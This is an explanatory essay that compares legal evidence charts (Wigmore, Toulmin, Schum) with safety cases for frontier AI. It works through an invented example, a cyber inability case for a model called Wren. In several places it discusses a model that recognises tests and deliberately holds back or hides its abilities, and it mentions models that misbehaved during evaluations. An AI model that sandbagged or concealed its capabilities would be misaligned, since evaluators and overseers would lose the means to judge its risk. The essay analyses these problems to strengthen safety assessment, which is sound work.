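# Legal Evidence Charts, Argumentation Theory and Safety Cases for AI

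## Safety cases and what they share with legal proof

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars, usually before someone decides to build, buy or license the system. Writers on AI often start from a similar definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which also calls for the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted that definition in 2024 for its work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

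Safety cases grew out of discontent with the way regulators of energy, petrochemicals and transport used to check designs against set rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that following rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, adds that rules are based on past failures, so they help less as new systems differ more from old ones. His main example is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which list 71 objectives for the most critical programs but don't explicitly say why meeting them all is enough. Airliners have a long record of safe flying to support relying on these objectives, but a new kind of system has no such record, so its makers have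 to state their reasoning explicitly.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, though most practitioners think they do. Critics argue that a good safety case is very hard to write or review, and that a poor one gives false comfort.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. The evidence is whatever the developer can offer to support the claim, such as test results, design documents and records from use. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a rule that links the two.

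Suppose a developer wants to show that a model, M, cannot break into a company's network by itself. The smallest useful diagram of the argument has three boxes, whose names differ between the two common notations.

| What the box contains | Name in CAE | Name in GSN |
|---|---|---|
| M cannot break into a defended company network without human help. | Claim | Goal |
| Any such break-in needs certain skills. The test tasks cover those skills, so a model that fails them after determined coaching lacks the ability. | Argument | Strategy |
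| M completed none of 40 staged break-ins, even after extra training on worked examples. | Evidence | Solution |

CAE stands for Claims-Argument-Evidence and comes from the British firm Adelard. GSN, or Goal Structuring Notation, comes from the University of York. On paper they differ mainly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows: CAE arrows run up from the evidence to the claim, while GSN arrows run down from the claim to its support. Rushby finds a larger difference in how people use them. CAE users put their effort into the middle box, which can run to considerable length, and GSN users put theirs into the overall structure, so that a reader can get the thrust of the case from the diagram. For M, the 40 failures are easy to check and the middle box is where a reviewer would want to argue. (CAE's middle box also has a philosophical ancestor, since Stephen Toulmin's work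 on argument influenced some of the pioneers of the field.)

In real cases, the top claim (the conclusion the whole case is meant to establish) rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims or on evidence. One item of evidence may support several steps, which saves work but lets a single bad test damage several branches. The top claim also needs a scope. In a sketch for an imaginary model open to anyone with a free online account, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, and for a set amount of further training. The developer must write a new case for anything beyond those allowances.

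Rushby calls these steps inductive, meaning that the evidence can strongly support a claim without proving it. M might succeed on a forty-first task, or on the same forty with a cleverer prompt. Further evidence from the developer that the testers were skilled should raise a reader's confidence, but the step would still be inductive.

### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

Safety cases for frontier AI rely on a few types of argument. In an inability argument, developers claim that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. In a safeguards argument, they accept that the model may be able to cause the harm, but claim that measures such as filters, monitoring and limits on access prevent harmful use of that ability. In a trustworthiness argument, they claim that the model could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as they intend. *Safety Cases* (Clymer,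 Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls the safeguards type "control" and adds deference for a later stage, when humans would rely on the judgment of AI advisers that had earned credibility. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models improved.

That movement is now visible. In 2024 AISI wrote that capability tests were enough to rule out certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because models were then too weak to pose them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic can therefore no longer use an inability argument for that harm, and the general release of Fable 5.1 depends on safeguards. For novel weapons the company still relies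 on inability, because it judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts such work requires. So one model can need both kinds of argument, even within biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, describes the same plan for the successor models. Fable is available to everyone, with strong biological and cybersecurity safeguards, and organizations must apply for Mythos.

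### Safety cases and risk reports in late 2026

Few AI developers publish anything that an aviation engineer would recognize as a full safety case. The nearest current document is Anthropic's Risk Report, which is looser. Before 2026, Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. In it, the company had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible". When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it made regular Risk Reports a requirement.

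Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the threats, the evidence about the models, the protections in place and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Because it weighs benefits, a Risk Report may conclude that a substantial risk is worth running, whereas a safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are closer to a safety case, since they say a developer "should make a strong argument" that given harms will not follow. Anthropic adds that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

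The part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) that most resembles a safety case concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic sets out eight numbered claims, several with subclaims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine human oversight deliberately. Claim 3 is that severe, undetected misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments in training models to misbehave, the details of the training itself and the company's alignment tests. On each of these grounds alone, Anthropic rates such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining four moderate ratings into a strong one is reasonable if the four lines of support are largely independent, but much less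 so if they depend on the same evidence or assumptions.

In September Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Outsiders also have some part in the process, though people disagree about how much their reviews can correct a developer's bias. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, was based on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not.

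Google DeepMind used the term "safety case" in 2024, when its safety framework included a level of protection called "safety case with red team validation". A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI had also published a safety framework by then. Buhl and colleagues warn against confusing safety frameworks with safety cases. A framework is a company-wide plan that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and the protections required at each one. A safety case concerns one system and must also justify the thresholds, since a model can pass every test in a framework whose thresholds are wrong. Frameworks have had more effect on the law so far. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes them as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

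In 2024, AISI set out to write "sketches", which were partial safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, with guesses where evidence was missing. It thought full cases for such models were impossible at the time because too many scientific questions were open. Two years later, Lee and colleagues still find no common structure that developers can reuse. They attribute this to the nature of AI systems, since developers discover much of what a model can do after training it, whereas engineers specify an aircraft part before building it. A business that builds on another company's model may also find that the model has changed without notice, which changes the business's safety case too.

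### The problem that courts share

A company deciding whether to release an AI system has many test results, but none are conclusive and experts disagree about what they mean. Delaying the decision also has drawbacks. Courts routinely face the same difficulty. They must reach a verdict even though witnesses misremember, documents go missing, and the two sides want opposite conclusions.

In law, the fact-finder decides what the evidence has established. This is the jury in some trials and the judge in others. AI has no settled counterpart. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on whether a risk assessment is adequate,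 whereas a court would not let a party decide its own case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* distinguishes what a party produces in court from the fact it is meant to prove, and the distinction also matters in safety cases. For example, an expert testifies that the fingerprints in a burgled room match those of the accused. The fact-finder infers that the accused left the prints, hence was in the room, and hence may have been the thief. If cross-examination then shows that the expert lied, the testimony stays on the record but no longer supports the fact it was meant to prove. The same can happen with M's test log. If an engineer discovers that the test software crashed before M could act, the log will still show 0 out of 40, but that result will no longer support the safety case.

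The likelihood ratio is a common measure of how much one sound item of evidence should change a fact-finder's belief in a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The encyclopedia's example comes from the legal scholar Richard Lempert. The perpetrator left type A blood at the scene, and the accused has type A blood, as does half of the suspect population. The blood at the scene was certain to be type A if the accused is guilty, a probability of 1.0, but the probability is 0.5 if the accused is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1.

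This does not make guilt twice as likely as innocence. Suppose eleven people could have committed the crime and nothing else tells them apart. The odds on the accused start at 1 to 10. About five of the other ten will also have type A blood, so after the match the odds are 1 to 5, a probability of roughly 17%. The general rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

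The same calculation works for M, using invented numbers. The claim is that M lacks the ability to break into networks, and the evidence is that it failed all 40 tasks. A model without the ability would almost certainly fail, so the first probability is close to 1.0. A model with the ability might also fail, because the testers prompted it badly or because it held back. If careful testing lowers that second probability to 0.25, the ratio is 4 to 1, and a reviewer who began at even odds should now consider the claim 80% likely. If careless testing leaves it at 0.8, the same 40 failures give a ratio of only 1.25 to 1, and the reviewer should consider the claim only about 56% likely. Most of the work in an inability argument therefore goes into showing that a capable model would not have failed.

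Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so on a strict reading it is irrelevant. The legal scholar Ronald Allen objects that courts hear such evidence anyway. Suppose the prosecution says the accused drove to a town to commit a murder, and the defence says he went to visit his mother. The fact that he drove there may fit both stories equally well, but a court will still hear it. Defenders of the ratio answer that courts can hear evidence for other reasons, such as that it helps them follow the rest of the case. Allen's objection counts against using the ratio to define legal relevance, but not against using it to measure how much an item of evidence should change an opinion.

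The 1-to-1 result is a serious practical danger for a safety case. We would expect good behaviour under test from a trustworthy model, but also from an untrustworthy one that could recognize the test and hide. This is why Claim 1 matters so much in Anthropic's August report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a walk-through on the forum LessWrong, points out that many of the later claims have the same form: Anthropic has seen no sign of a given problem, the models probably could not have hidden it, and so the problem is probably absent. If Claim 1 is wrong, the likelihood ratios behind several other claims move towards 1 together, including some behind the four subclaims of Claim 3.

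Lawyers and philosophers have worked on parts of this problem for more than a century. John Henry Wigmore, an American evidence scholar, devised a chart, with a numbered list of propositions, to show how each item of evidence in a trial bears on what a party must prove. In the 1950s, the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished the grounds of an argument from its warrant, the rule that justifies the step from grounds to claim, and allowed for rebuttals. The law of proof assigns one side the burden of establishing a claim and sets how strong the evidence must be, so a court can reach a verdict while doubt remains.

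## Wigmore charts: how trial evidence is diagrammed

John Henry Wigmore, a professor and dean of law at Northwestern University, became famous for a huge treatise on the law of evidence, first published in 1904–5. The treatise dealt mainly with admissibility, the rules about which evidence a jury may hear. *Wigmore's Chart Method* (Goodwin, 2000) recounts that he then seems to have decided something was missing, because lawyers had no systematic way to work out what the admitted evidence proved. He proposed one in 1913, in an article, "The Problem of Proof", and a thick textbook, *The Principles of Judicial Proof*, whose third and last edition came out in 1937.

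Jurors hear evidence piece by piece but have to judge all of it together at the end. Wigmore saw in this "a danger of omission or of inferior attention" (quoted in Hay 2008, *The Demoiselles d'Evanston*), so he proposed putting the whole case on one sheet of paper. He didn't promise that this would produce the right verdict. He thought a chart could show only "what our belief actually is, and how we have reached it", because he believed nobody had yet found laws of logic for weighing a mixed mass of evidence.

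### The key list and the symbols

Wigmore called his numbered list of propositions the key list. The chart contains only the numbers, each inside a shape, and lines that show how the propositions bear on one another.

The ultimate probandum (Latin for "thing to be proved") is at the top of the chart and corresponds to the top claim of a safety case. The second layer contains the penultimate probanda, the few propositions that together establish the ultimate probandum. Schum (2013), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, lists four for a charge of first-degree murder: the victim was killed, the defendant did it, the defendant meant to do it, and the defendant planned it beforehand. The law fixes this second layer, and Schum knows of no other field with this advantage. A developer who wants to show that model M cannot break into a company's network has to choose the second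 layer and defend the choice.

Facts that the charter (the person drawing the chart) infers from other facts are further down, and the evidence is at the bottom. Wigmore gave different shapes to testimony, circumstances, explanations and corroboration. In these charts, an explanation is a fact that one side offers to explain away the other side's evidence, and corroboration is a reply that rules out the explanation.

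| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Square | Testimony: a witness asserted something under oath |
| Circle | Circumstance: any other fact that supports a conclusion |
| Triangle on the left | Explanation: a fact that weakens an inference |
| Triangle on the right | Corroboration: a fact that answers an explanation |
| Upward arrow | The lower proposition supports the upper one |
| Infinity sign | The judge or jury saw or heard this directly |
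| Paragraph sign | The court accepts this without proof, as common knowledge |
| Dot inside a shape | The charter believes the proposition (two dots for strong belief) |
| Question mark inside a shape | The charter doubts it |
| Small circle inside a shape | The charter disbelieves it |

Wigmore's system had many more symbols. He left one side off a shape if the fact counted against the ultimate probandum, doubled another side if the opposing party had introduced the fact, and had other marks for the strength of each arrow. Goodwin notes that Wigmore did not use many of the marks for strength and belief in his own charts.

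The most useful feature is the layout. Support runs up the page and objections run across it, so a triangle on the left with nothing opposite it is an unanswered objection. Readers can also easily check that every line of argument ends at the bottom in something the court perceived or accepts without proof. Jurors may doubt that a victim has identified the right man, but they all heard her identify him. Goodwin points out that Wigmore therefore does not have to say how to test an argument's starting points. Reviewers of a safety case are often in a weaker position, because they read the developer's account of a test instead of seeing it themselves.

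### The Umilian case

In February 1901 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of Franciszek Umilian for murdering Casimer Jedrusik. Both men were labourers on a farm in Granby. Jedrusik disappeared on December 31, 1899, and searchers found his headless body the following April, in a sack at the bottom of an unused well near the farm's horse barn. The court's opinion, *Commonwealth vs. Franciszek Umilian* (Knowlton, 1901), summarized the evidence. Umilian had ample opportunity, and it seemed that nobody else could have killed Jedrusik undetected. Before the body was found, a witness saw Umilian lift a plank off the well and look down. In mid-January he gave away Jedrusik's rubber boots, saying he did not think Jedrusik would come back.

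Wigmore charted the case from this opinion, and one major branch of his chart concerns motive. Six weeks before the disappearance, Umilian had asked a priest to marry him to a maid from Keith's house. The priest had received a letter, signed with a false name, alleging that Umilian already had a wife and children in the old country. He refused to perform the marriage, sent someone to investigate, and then married the couple. The letter turned out to be from Jedrusik. Here is Wigmore's key list for this branch, shortened and reworded.

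| No. | Proposition | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Umilian felt a vengeful, murderous emotion towards Jedrusik. | Conclusion of the branch |
| 9 | Jedrusik had falsely accused him of intending bigamy, to stop his wedding. | Supports 8 |
| 10 | A priest received a letter making the accusation. | Supports 9 |
| 12 | Jedrusik wrote it, under a false name. | Supports 9 |
| 14 | The priest told Umilian of the letter and at first refused to marry him. | Supports 9 |
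| 16 | The letter was untrue. | Supports 9 |
| 18 | The wedding went ahead, so Umilian would have had no strong wish for revenge. | Explanation |
| 19 | He saw Jedrusik every day, so the wound must have rankled. | Corroboration |
| 20 | His wife stayed on at the farm, so jealousy probably continued. | Corroboration |
| 21 | He made threats against Jedrusik between the wedding and the disappearance. | Shows the emotion in 8 |
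| 23 | On the last day he accused Jedrusik of stealing from Keith. | Shows the emotion in 8 |
| 25 | Nothing shows that this accusation was false, so it may not have been malicious. | Explanation of 23 |

Most of the missing numbers belong to squares for the witnesses. Wigmore could not name these witnesses because he worked from an appeal opinion rather than a trial transcript.

The main argument runs upward from the witnesses to the letter, from the letter to the injury in item 9, and from the injury to the emotion in item 8. Item 18, on the left, is an objection to the last step, on the grounds that a man who got his wedding in the end has little to avenge. Items 19 and 20, on the right, are reasons why the anger would have lasted, given in reply to that objection.

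No entry in this branch states that Umilian knew who had written the letter, which Jedrusik wrote under a false name. Without that knowledge, item 9 gives Umilian a grievance only against some unknown person. Knowlton's summary largely fills this gap, since it mentions evidence that Umilian was very angry with Jedrusik and threatened vengeance. Item 16 is also stronger than its source, because Knowlton wrote only that the letter's contents "did not appear to be true". Both problems are easier to catch in a key list than in a page of prose, because the reader can stop at each arrow and check the assumptions behind it.

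### The modern version in seven steps

Law students who learn the method today mostly learn a simplified, seven-step version from *Analysis of Evidence*. Terence Anderson and William Twining, both law professors, published the first edition in 1991. David Schum, who came to the subject from engineering and intelligence analysis, joined them for the second in 2005.

1. Fix the standpoint. The charters write down who they are, what stage the case has reached, what information they can get and what they want to find out. A detective is looking for new leads, whereas an appeal judge has a closed file.
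2. State the ultimate probandum exactly. "Umilian murdered Jedrusik" is a different proposition from "there was evidence to warrant the verdict", and Knowlton's court had to decide only the second.
3. Break it down into penultimate probanda. For Umilian these would be that Jedrusik was dead, that Umilian caused his death, that he did so intentionally, and that he had no lawful excuse.
4. Set out the main theories of the case, meaning the best short account available to each side. This keeps the work within bounds. If both sides accept that the victim is dead, the charter can give that point one line and spend the time on who did it.
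5. Record the evidence in the key list, with one simple statement to each number.
6. Draw the chart. Drawing usually shows that some entries need rewording and that others are missing, so the charter goes back and forth between the chart and the list.
7. Check the whole. Each step should make sense with "because" on the way down and "therefore" on the way up. If only "and then" fits, the charter has slipped from arguing into telling a story.

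This version uses only about ten symbols. It keeps the squares and circles but drops most of Wigmore's marks for strength of belief. Its larger change is a new symbol, G, for generalizations.

### The generalization behind each link

Every arrow depends on a generalization, a background belief about how things usually go. The step from item 9 to item 8 assumes roughly that a man whose wedding someone has tried to wreck with a lie is more likely than other men to want to hurt the liar. Under the modern method, the person drawing the chart includes such beliefs in the key list, where anyone can dispute them.

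In a French case, police suspected a 19-year-old hotel maid of stealing a watch worth €30,000. They found only four text messages on her phone and concluded that she had deleted the rest to conceal her guilt. Leclerc, Vergès and Vial (2022), in *Turning a graphical method of evidential reasoning into an operational tool*, use the case to separate what the police had found from what they had inferred. The phone showed only that there were few messages. Inferring that she had deleted some requires assuming that people her age send a great many, and inferring that she did so to hide a theft requires the further assumption that suspects who delete messages do it for that reason.

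Scholars disagree about whether Wigmore himself wanted generalizations on the chart. Schum writes that he did. Goodwin says he firmly opposed them, with rare exceptions, and her evidence is better because she quotes his reasons at length. Wigmore thought lawyers in court argue directly from one fact to another, so a chart that included generalizations would misdescribe what they do. He also thought adding a generalization was useless, since the court would then have to decide whether to accept it, which is an inference of the same kind as before. He made an exception where something more than common sense supported the generalization, such as an expert's testimony that nobody could have seen clearly from a given spot.

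Goodwin offers her own defence, using an example from the Roman teacher Quintilian. A man has blood on his cloak, which is some evidence that he was involved in a stabbing. The obvious generalization, that people with bloody cloaks have probably been involved in stabbings, looks false, and few of us have the experience to judge it. Goodwin would have the charter list the innocent explanations instead, with the argument getting stronger as each one is ruled out. The man may have sacrificed a chicken, but a neighbour testifies that he is an atheist and never sacrifices. He may have had a nosebleed, but a doctor has examined his nose and found it sound.

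Her example works against a badly worded generalization. A comparative version, such as "a man with blood on his cloak is more likely to have been at the stabbing than a man without", holds up better. The method of elimination works only if the person drawing the chart can think of the explanations to eliminate. Everyone knows about nosebleeds, but people have much less experience of the ways an AI model can fail a test it was able to pass. Someone writing a safety case therefore has more reason than a trial lawyer to write the generalizations down and find evidence for them.

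Some generalizations are prejudices. Anderson and colleagues call their chapter on generalizations "Necessary but dangerous", and they separate beliefs that rest on science or personal experience from those that people hold by intuition. Wigmore's own work shows the danger. Hay describes his proposal that no rape case should go to trial until a psychiatrist had examined the woman. Hay also describes passages in Wigmore's 1913 textbook, taken from the criminologist Hans Gross, that call dishonesty a feminine trait. Someone who believed this could put a question mark on a woman's testimony, and Wigmore's kind of chart would not show the reason.

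### Testing a witness

Because a witness can be wrong, testimony needs its own short chain of reasoning. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence*, first consider the witness's credibility and then ask how strongly the event, if it took place, bears on guilt.

Schum splits a witness's credibility into three tests. The first is truthfulness, or whether she believes what she is saying. The second is objectivity, or whether she based that belief on what she saw or heard rather than on what she expected or wanted. The third is how well she could observe, given conditions such as the light, the distance and the state of her eyes at the time. An honest witness may have seen what she expected to see, and a witness who is both honest and unbiased may have been too far away to see clearly.

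Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane applied Wigmore's method to the case of Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists convicted by a jury in 1921 of killing a payroll guard in Massachusetts. The state executed them in 1927, and people still argue about whether they were guilty. Kadane and Schum charted 395 items of evidence, 226 from the trial and 169 from later years. They judged that 164 bore directly on what the prosecution had to prove. The other 231 were what Schum calls ancillary evidence, or evidence about the strength of other evidence.

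For example, a factory worker named Peiser testified that he heard shots, looked out of a window and saw Sacco at the scene. Constantino, who worked with him, testified that Peiser and several others had dived under a workbench when the shooting began. Peiser's location has no direct bearing on whether Sacco shot anyone, but it greatly affects what Peiser could have seen. Nobody can replay the crime a hundred times to measure his accuracy, so Schum argues that it should be estimated from ancillary evidence like this. Evidence that M's testers were skilled has the same role in a safety case.

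Schum turns credibility into a likelihood ratio. Let *h* be the probability that Peiser would report seeing Sacco if Sacco was there, and *f* the probability that he would report it if Sacco was not. Let *p* be the probability that Sacco was at the scene even though he did not shoot the guard. If he did shoot the guard, he was certainly there. The formula then simplifies to:

likelihood ratio = *h* ÷ (*f* + *p* × (*h* − *f*))

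Suppose, with invented numbers, that *h* is 0.8 and that *f* and *p* are both 0.1. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.17, or about 4.7 to 1. If we conclude from Constantino's account that Peiser was half guessing, and raise *f* to 0.5, the ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1. Even a perfect witness could not raise the ratio above 10 to 1, because there is still a one-in-ten chance that Sacco would have been there if he was innocent.

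A second witness, Wade, would say only that he saw a man who "looked like" Sacco. Schum shows that the value of this testimony depends on Peiser's. If Peiser was certainly right, someone who looked like Sacco was there, and Wade's testimony adds nothing. If Wade is instead as accurate as Peiser first seemed, and there was a 5% chance of a lookalike at the scene if Sacco was absent, Schum's formula for the second witness gives Wade's testimony a ratio of about 4 to 1 by itself, but only about 1.8 to 1 after Peiser's. Multiplying the two separate ratios would give nearly 19 to 1, but the correct figure is about 8 to 1. The four subclaims in Anthropic's August report could be overcounted in the same way if they overlap.

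### Why lawyers seldom draw charts

Wigmore taught the method to his own students, but it had almost no effect on the legal profession and was nearly forgotten by the 1960s. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley introduced tree diagrams of arguments independently in 1950. Interest in Wigmore's charts revived in the late 1960s, when Schum came across his book in a library basement, and grew faster in the 1980s, though it has remained largely academic. Leclerc and colleagues found no sign that judges had ever relied on the charts. Several computer programs, including Carneades, now help people draw such diagrams. Michael Holloway, a NASA engineer who has proposed text formats for safety cases, observes that people in law and philosophy, two fields with long experience of argument, prefer prose to diagrams.

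The usual complaint about Wigmore charts is that they take too long to make. Goodwin mentions a student's chart that was 37 feet long, and she received another with 613 propositions. Wigmore wanted all the evidence included and gave no rule for when to stop, so a determined doubter can always add another triangle on the left.

Leclerc and colleagues tried a simplified chart on working judges. In 2019 they trained 15 French magistrates in two sessions, using the complete files of two real cases, and collected their opinions through a questionnaire and discussions. The magistrates were used to listing points for and against the accused. Charting made them connect the points, which sometimes changed what the evidence appeared to show. In the case of the hotel maid, she said she had gone into the guest's room to close a window, but a police summary of the corridor video put her there for two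 minutes, far longer than she needed. When the researchers compared the summary with the detailed log, they saw that she might have been there for only 18 seconds, which made her story plausible. The charts also helped with writing judgments, especially acquittals for lack of evidence. But even simple cases could produce more than 100 items, and the researchers concluded that the method was impractical for everyday work.

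The study can't show whether charts lead to better verdicts. Leclerc and colleagues describe no comparison group that worked on the same files in prose, and they report no effect size. A fair test would randomly assign similar judges to charts or prose and compare their errors, agreement with one another and time taken.

The time it takes to draw a chart probably matters less to an AI developer than to a court. French judges received 607,000 criminal cases in 2019 that had not been settled by negotiation, while a developer releases a few major models a year, and the stakes of each decision are high. The person drawing the chart can also save time by including only the steps that the two sides dispute.

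A more serious complaint is that a chart records one person's judgment. Wigmore designed it to do this, but it becomes a problem when the person who drew the chart presents it to others as a neutral picture of the evidence. In the second French case, a man the study calls Lambert was accused of stabbing his neighbour. The researchers' chart listed six facts for the prosecution and three for the defence, and marked two of those three as doubtful. Yet the appeal court had acquitted Lambert, and a third of the magistrates also thought the evidence too weak to convict. Some magistrates accused the researchers of picking facts that favoured the prosecution. They also objected to the entry that the defendant "may have been present", and one pointed out that he either was or wasn't.

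The same chart omitted a gap in the police investigation that mattered to the magistrates. A neighbour had seen someone leave the building and get into a green car, but the police never followed this up. The chart had a place for the neighbour's statement but not for the missing investigation. Someone drawing the chart could add an entry for it, but would first have to notice the omission, which is hard to do from the case file alone. Someone charting a safety case could miss a test that nobody ran for the same reason.

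Goodwin found another limit while teaching the method. Charts work well when the choice is between "X did it" and "X did not do it", because each item of evidence then has its own possible explanation, which the person drawing the chart can address separately. They work badly when the rival theory is a single plot that explains away all the testimony, such as "Y did it and framed X". The person drawing the chart must then either copy the whole plot beside each square or reduce it to a brief note, and either way the reader can no longer judge the strength of the argument by eye. The suspicion that M was hiding its ability is a theory of this kind, since it would by itself explain all 40 failed break-ins.

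## A worked chart: arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Suppose a developer wants to release a small language model called Wren and claims that it gives a novice no material help with cyberattacks. This is an inability argument, and it is short enough to chart in full. Nobody appears to have published a Wigmore chart of an AI safety case, so the one below is only an illustration. Wren, its test scores and its witnesses are fictional, but the argument's outline comes from a real template.

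### The 2024 template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. It uses an inability argument because that was the simplest and best understood type, and developers mostly relied on it at the time.

The developer starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and lists "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as the water or energy supply. This person might be a data analyst with little knowledge of security, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spare. The model gives "uplift" if it enables the analyst to perform like someone in a higher tier, such as the next one up, an apprentice with one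 to three years of professional experience. The developer must test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model too weak for those is probably too weak for the rest.

Next, the developer replaces each risk model with proxy tasks, exercises that call on the same skills. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system, so grading is easy. The developer sets a threshold score for each tier of attacker, ideally from experiments in which real people of that tier attempt the tasks. Finally, the developer runs the tests and argues that the low scores are not due to underelicitation, a failure to bring out an ability that the model has. In the most demanding cases, testers guard against this by improving the prompts, tools and extra training until the gains level off.

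The template treats new kinds of attack separately, because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The developer promises to watch for such attacks after release and take the model offline if necessary. That may reduce the risk, but it does not show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, so the top claim about Wren covers only known kinds of attack.

This form of argument no longer fits the strongest models, whose developers rely on safeguards and restricted access. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches the replacement, an argument that a model with its safeguards in place does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold. The change has also reached cheaper models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes the first Sonnet model to launch with cyber safeguards, which it needed because its cyber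 abilities were comparable to those of the larger Claude Opus 5. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the budget model, Claude Haiku 5.5, is now better at finding vulnerabilities too. Developers still make inability claims, but mainly at higher thresholds. In September, for example, Anthropic saw no indication that Claude Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

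### The key list

In this key list, "novice" means the template's technical non-expert, and "material help" means enough help to bring that person to apprentice level. Propositions that rest on someone's report would be squares on the chart, and the others would be circles.

| No. | Proposition | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An engineer employed by the developer produces a log in which Wren solved 3 of 50 tasks on finding weaknesses. | Report |
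| 2 | The same engineer produces a log in which Wren solved 2 of 50 tasks on exploiting weaknesses. | Report |
| 3 | Wren solved only those five tasks. | 1, 2 |
| 4 | A contractor reports that ten apprentices, working without AI, each solved at least 15 tasks of each kind. | Report |
| 5 | Wren scored far below apprentice level. | 3, 4 |
| 6 | The test team reports that better prompts, more tools and extra training had stopped raising the scores. | Report |
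| 7 | The scores reflect nearly everything Wren can do on these tasks. | 6 |
| 8 | Wren lacks the skill to do the tasks at apprentice level. | 5, 7 |
| 9 | Three security experts state that the tasks require the same skills as real attacks. | Report |
| 10 | The tasks are fair stand-ins for real attacks. | 9 |
| 11 | Wren cannot find and exploit weaknesses in real systems at apprentice level. | 8, 10 |
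| 12 | A research firm reports that 8 of 40 novices with Wren completed a practice attack, and so did 8 of 40 without it. | Report |
| 13 | Wren does not bring a novice up to apprentice level at finding and exploiting weaknesses. | 11, 12 |
| 14 | A security agency's study rates the other serious kinds of attack as more technically demanding. | Report |
| 15 | A model that cannot help with finding and exploiting weaknesses cannot help with the other known kinds of attack. | 14 |
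| 16 | Wren gives a novice no material help with known kinds of cyberattack. | 13, 15 |

Nine of these propositions are inferences, and each needs a generalization, which Toulmin would call a warrant. On a full modern chart, the generalizations and rival explanations would have their own numbers and shapes, but they are easier to read side by side.

| Step to | Generalization | Best rival explanation |
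|---|---|---|
| 3 | Automatic logs usually match what a program did. | The engineer left out the runs in which Wren did well. |
| 5 | A group of working apprentices shows what apprentices can do. | The contractor recruited unusually good ones, so the threshold is too high. |
| 7 | When more effort stops raising a score, little ability remains hidden. | Every attempt used the same faulty software. |
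| 8 | A model that scores badly after thorough coaching lacks the skill. | Wren refused many tasks, or held back on purpose. |
| 10 | Experts can tell which exercises call on the skills of real work. | The developer showed them only tasks that Wren was known to fail. |
| 11 | Anyone who cannot do the exercises cannot do the real thing. | Many real systems have worse defences than the exercises. |
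| 13 | A helper who cannot do a job at some level rarely brings a beginner up to it. | The novice and Wren each supply what the other lacks. |
| 15 | A model that cannot help with an easy attack cannot help with a harder one. | Some attacks need good writing more than technical skill. |
| 16 | A novice who gets no material help with any known kind of attack gets none overall. | Wren lets the novice make many more attacks, though no better ones. |

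### Finding the weak links

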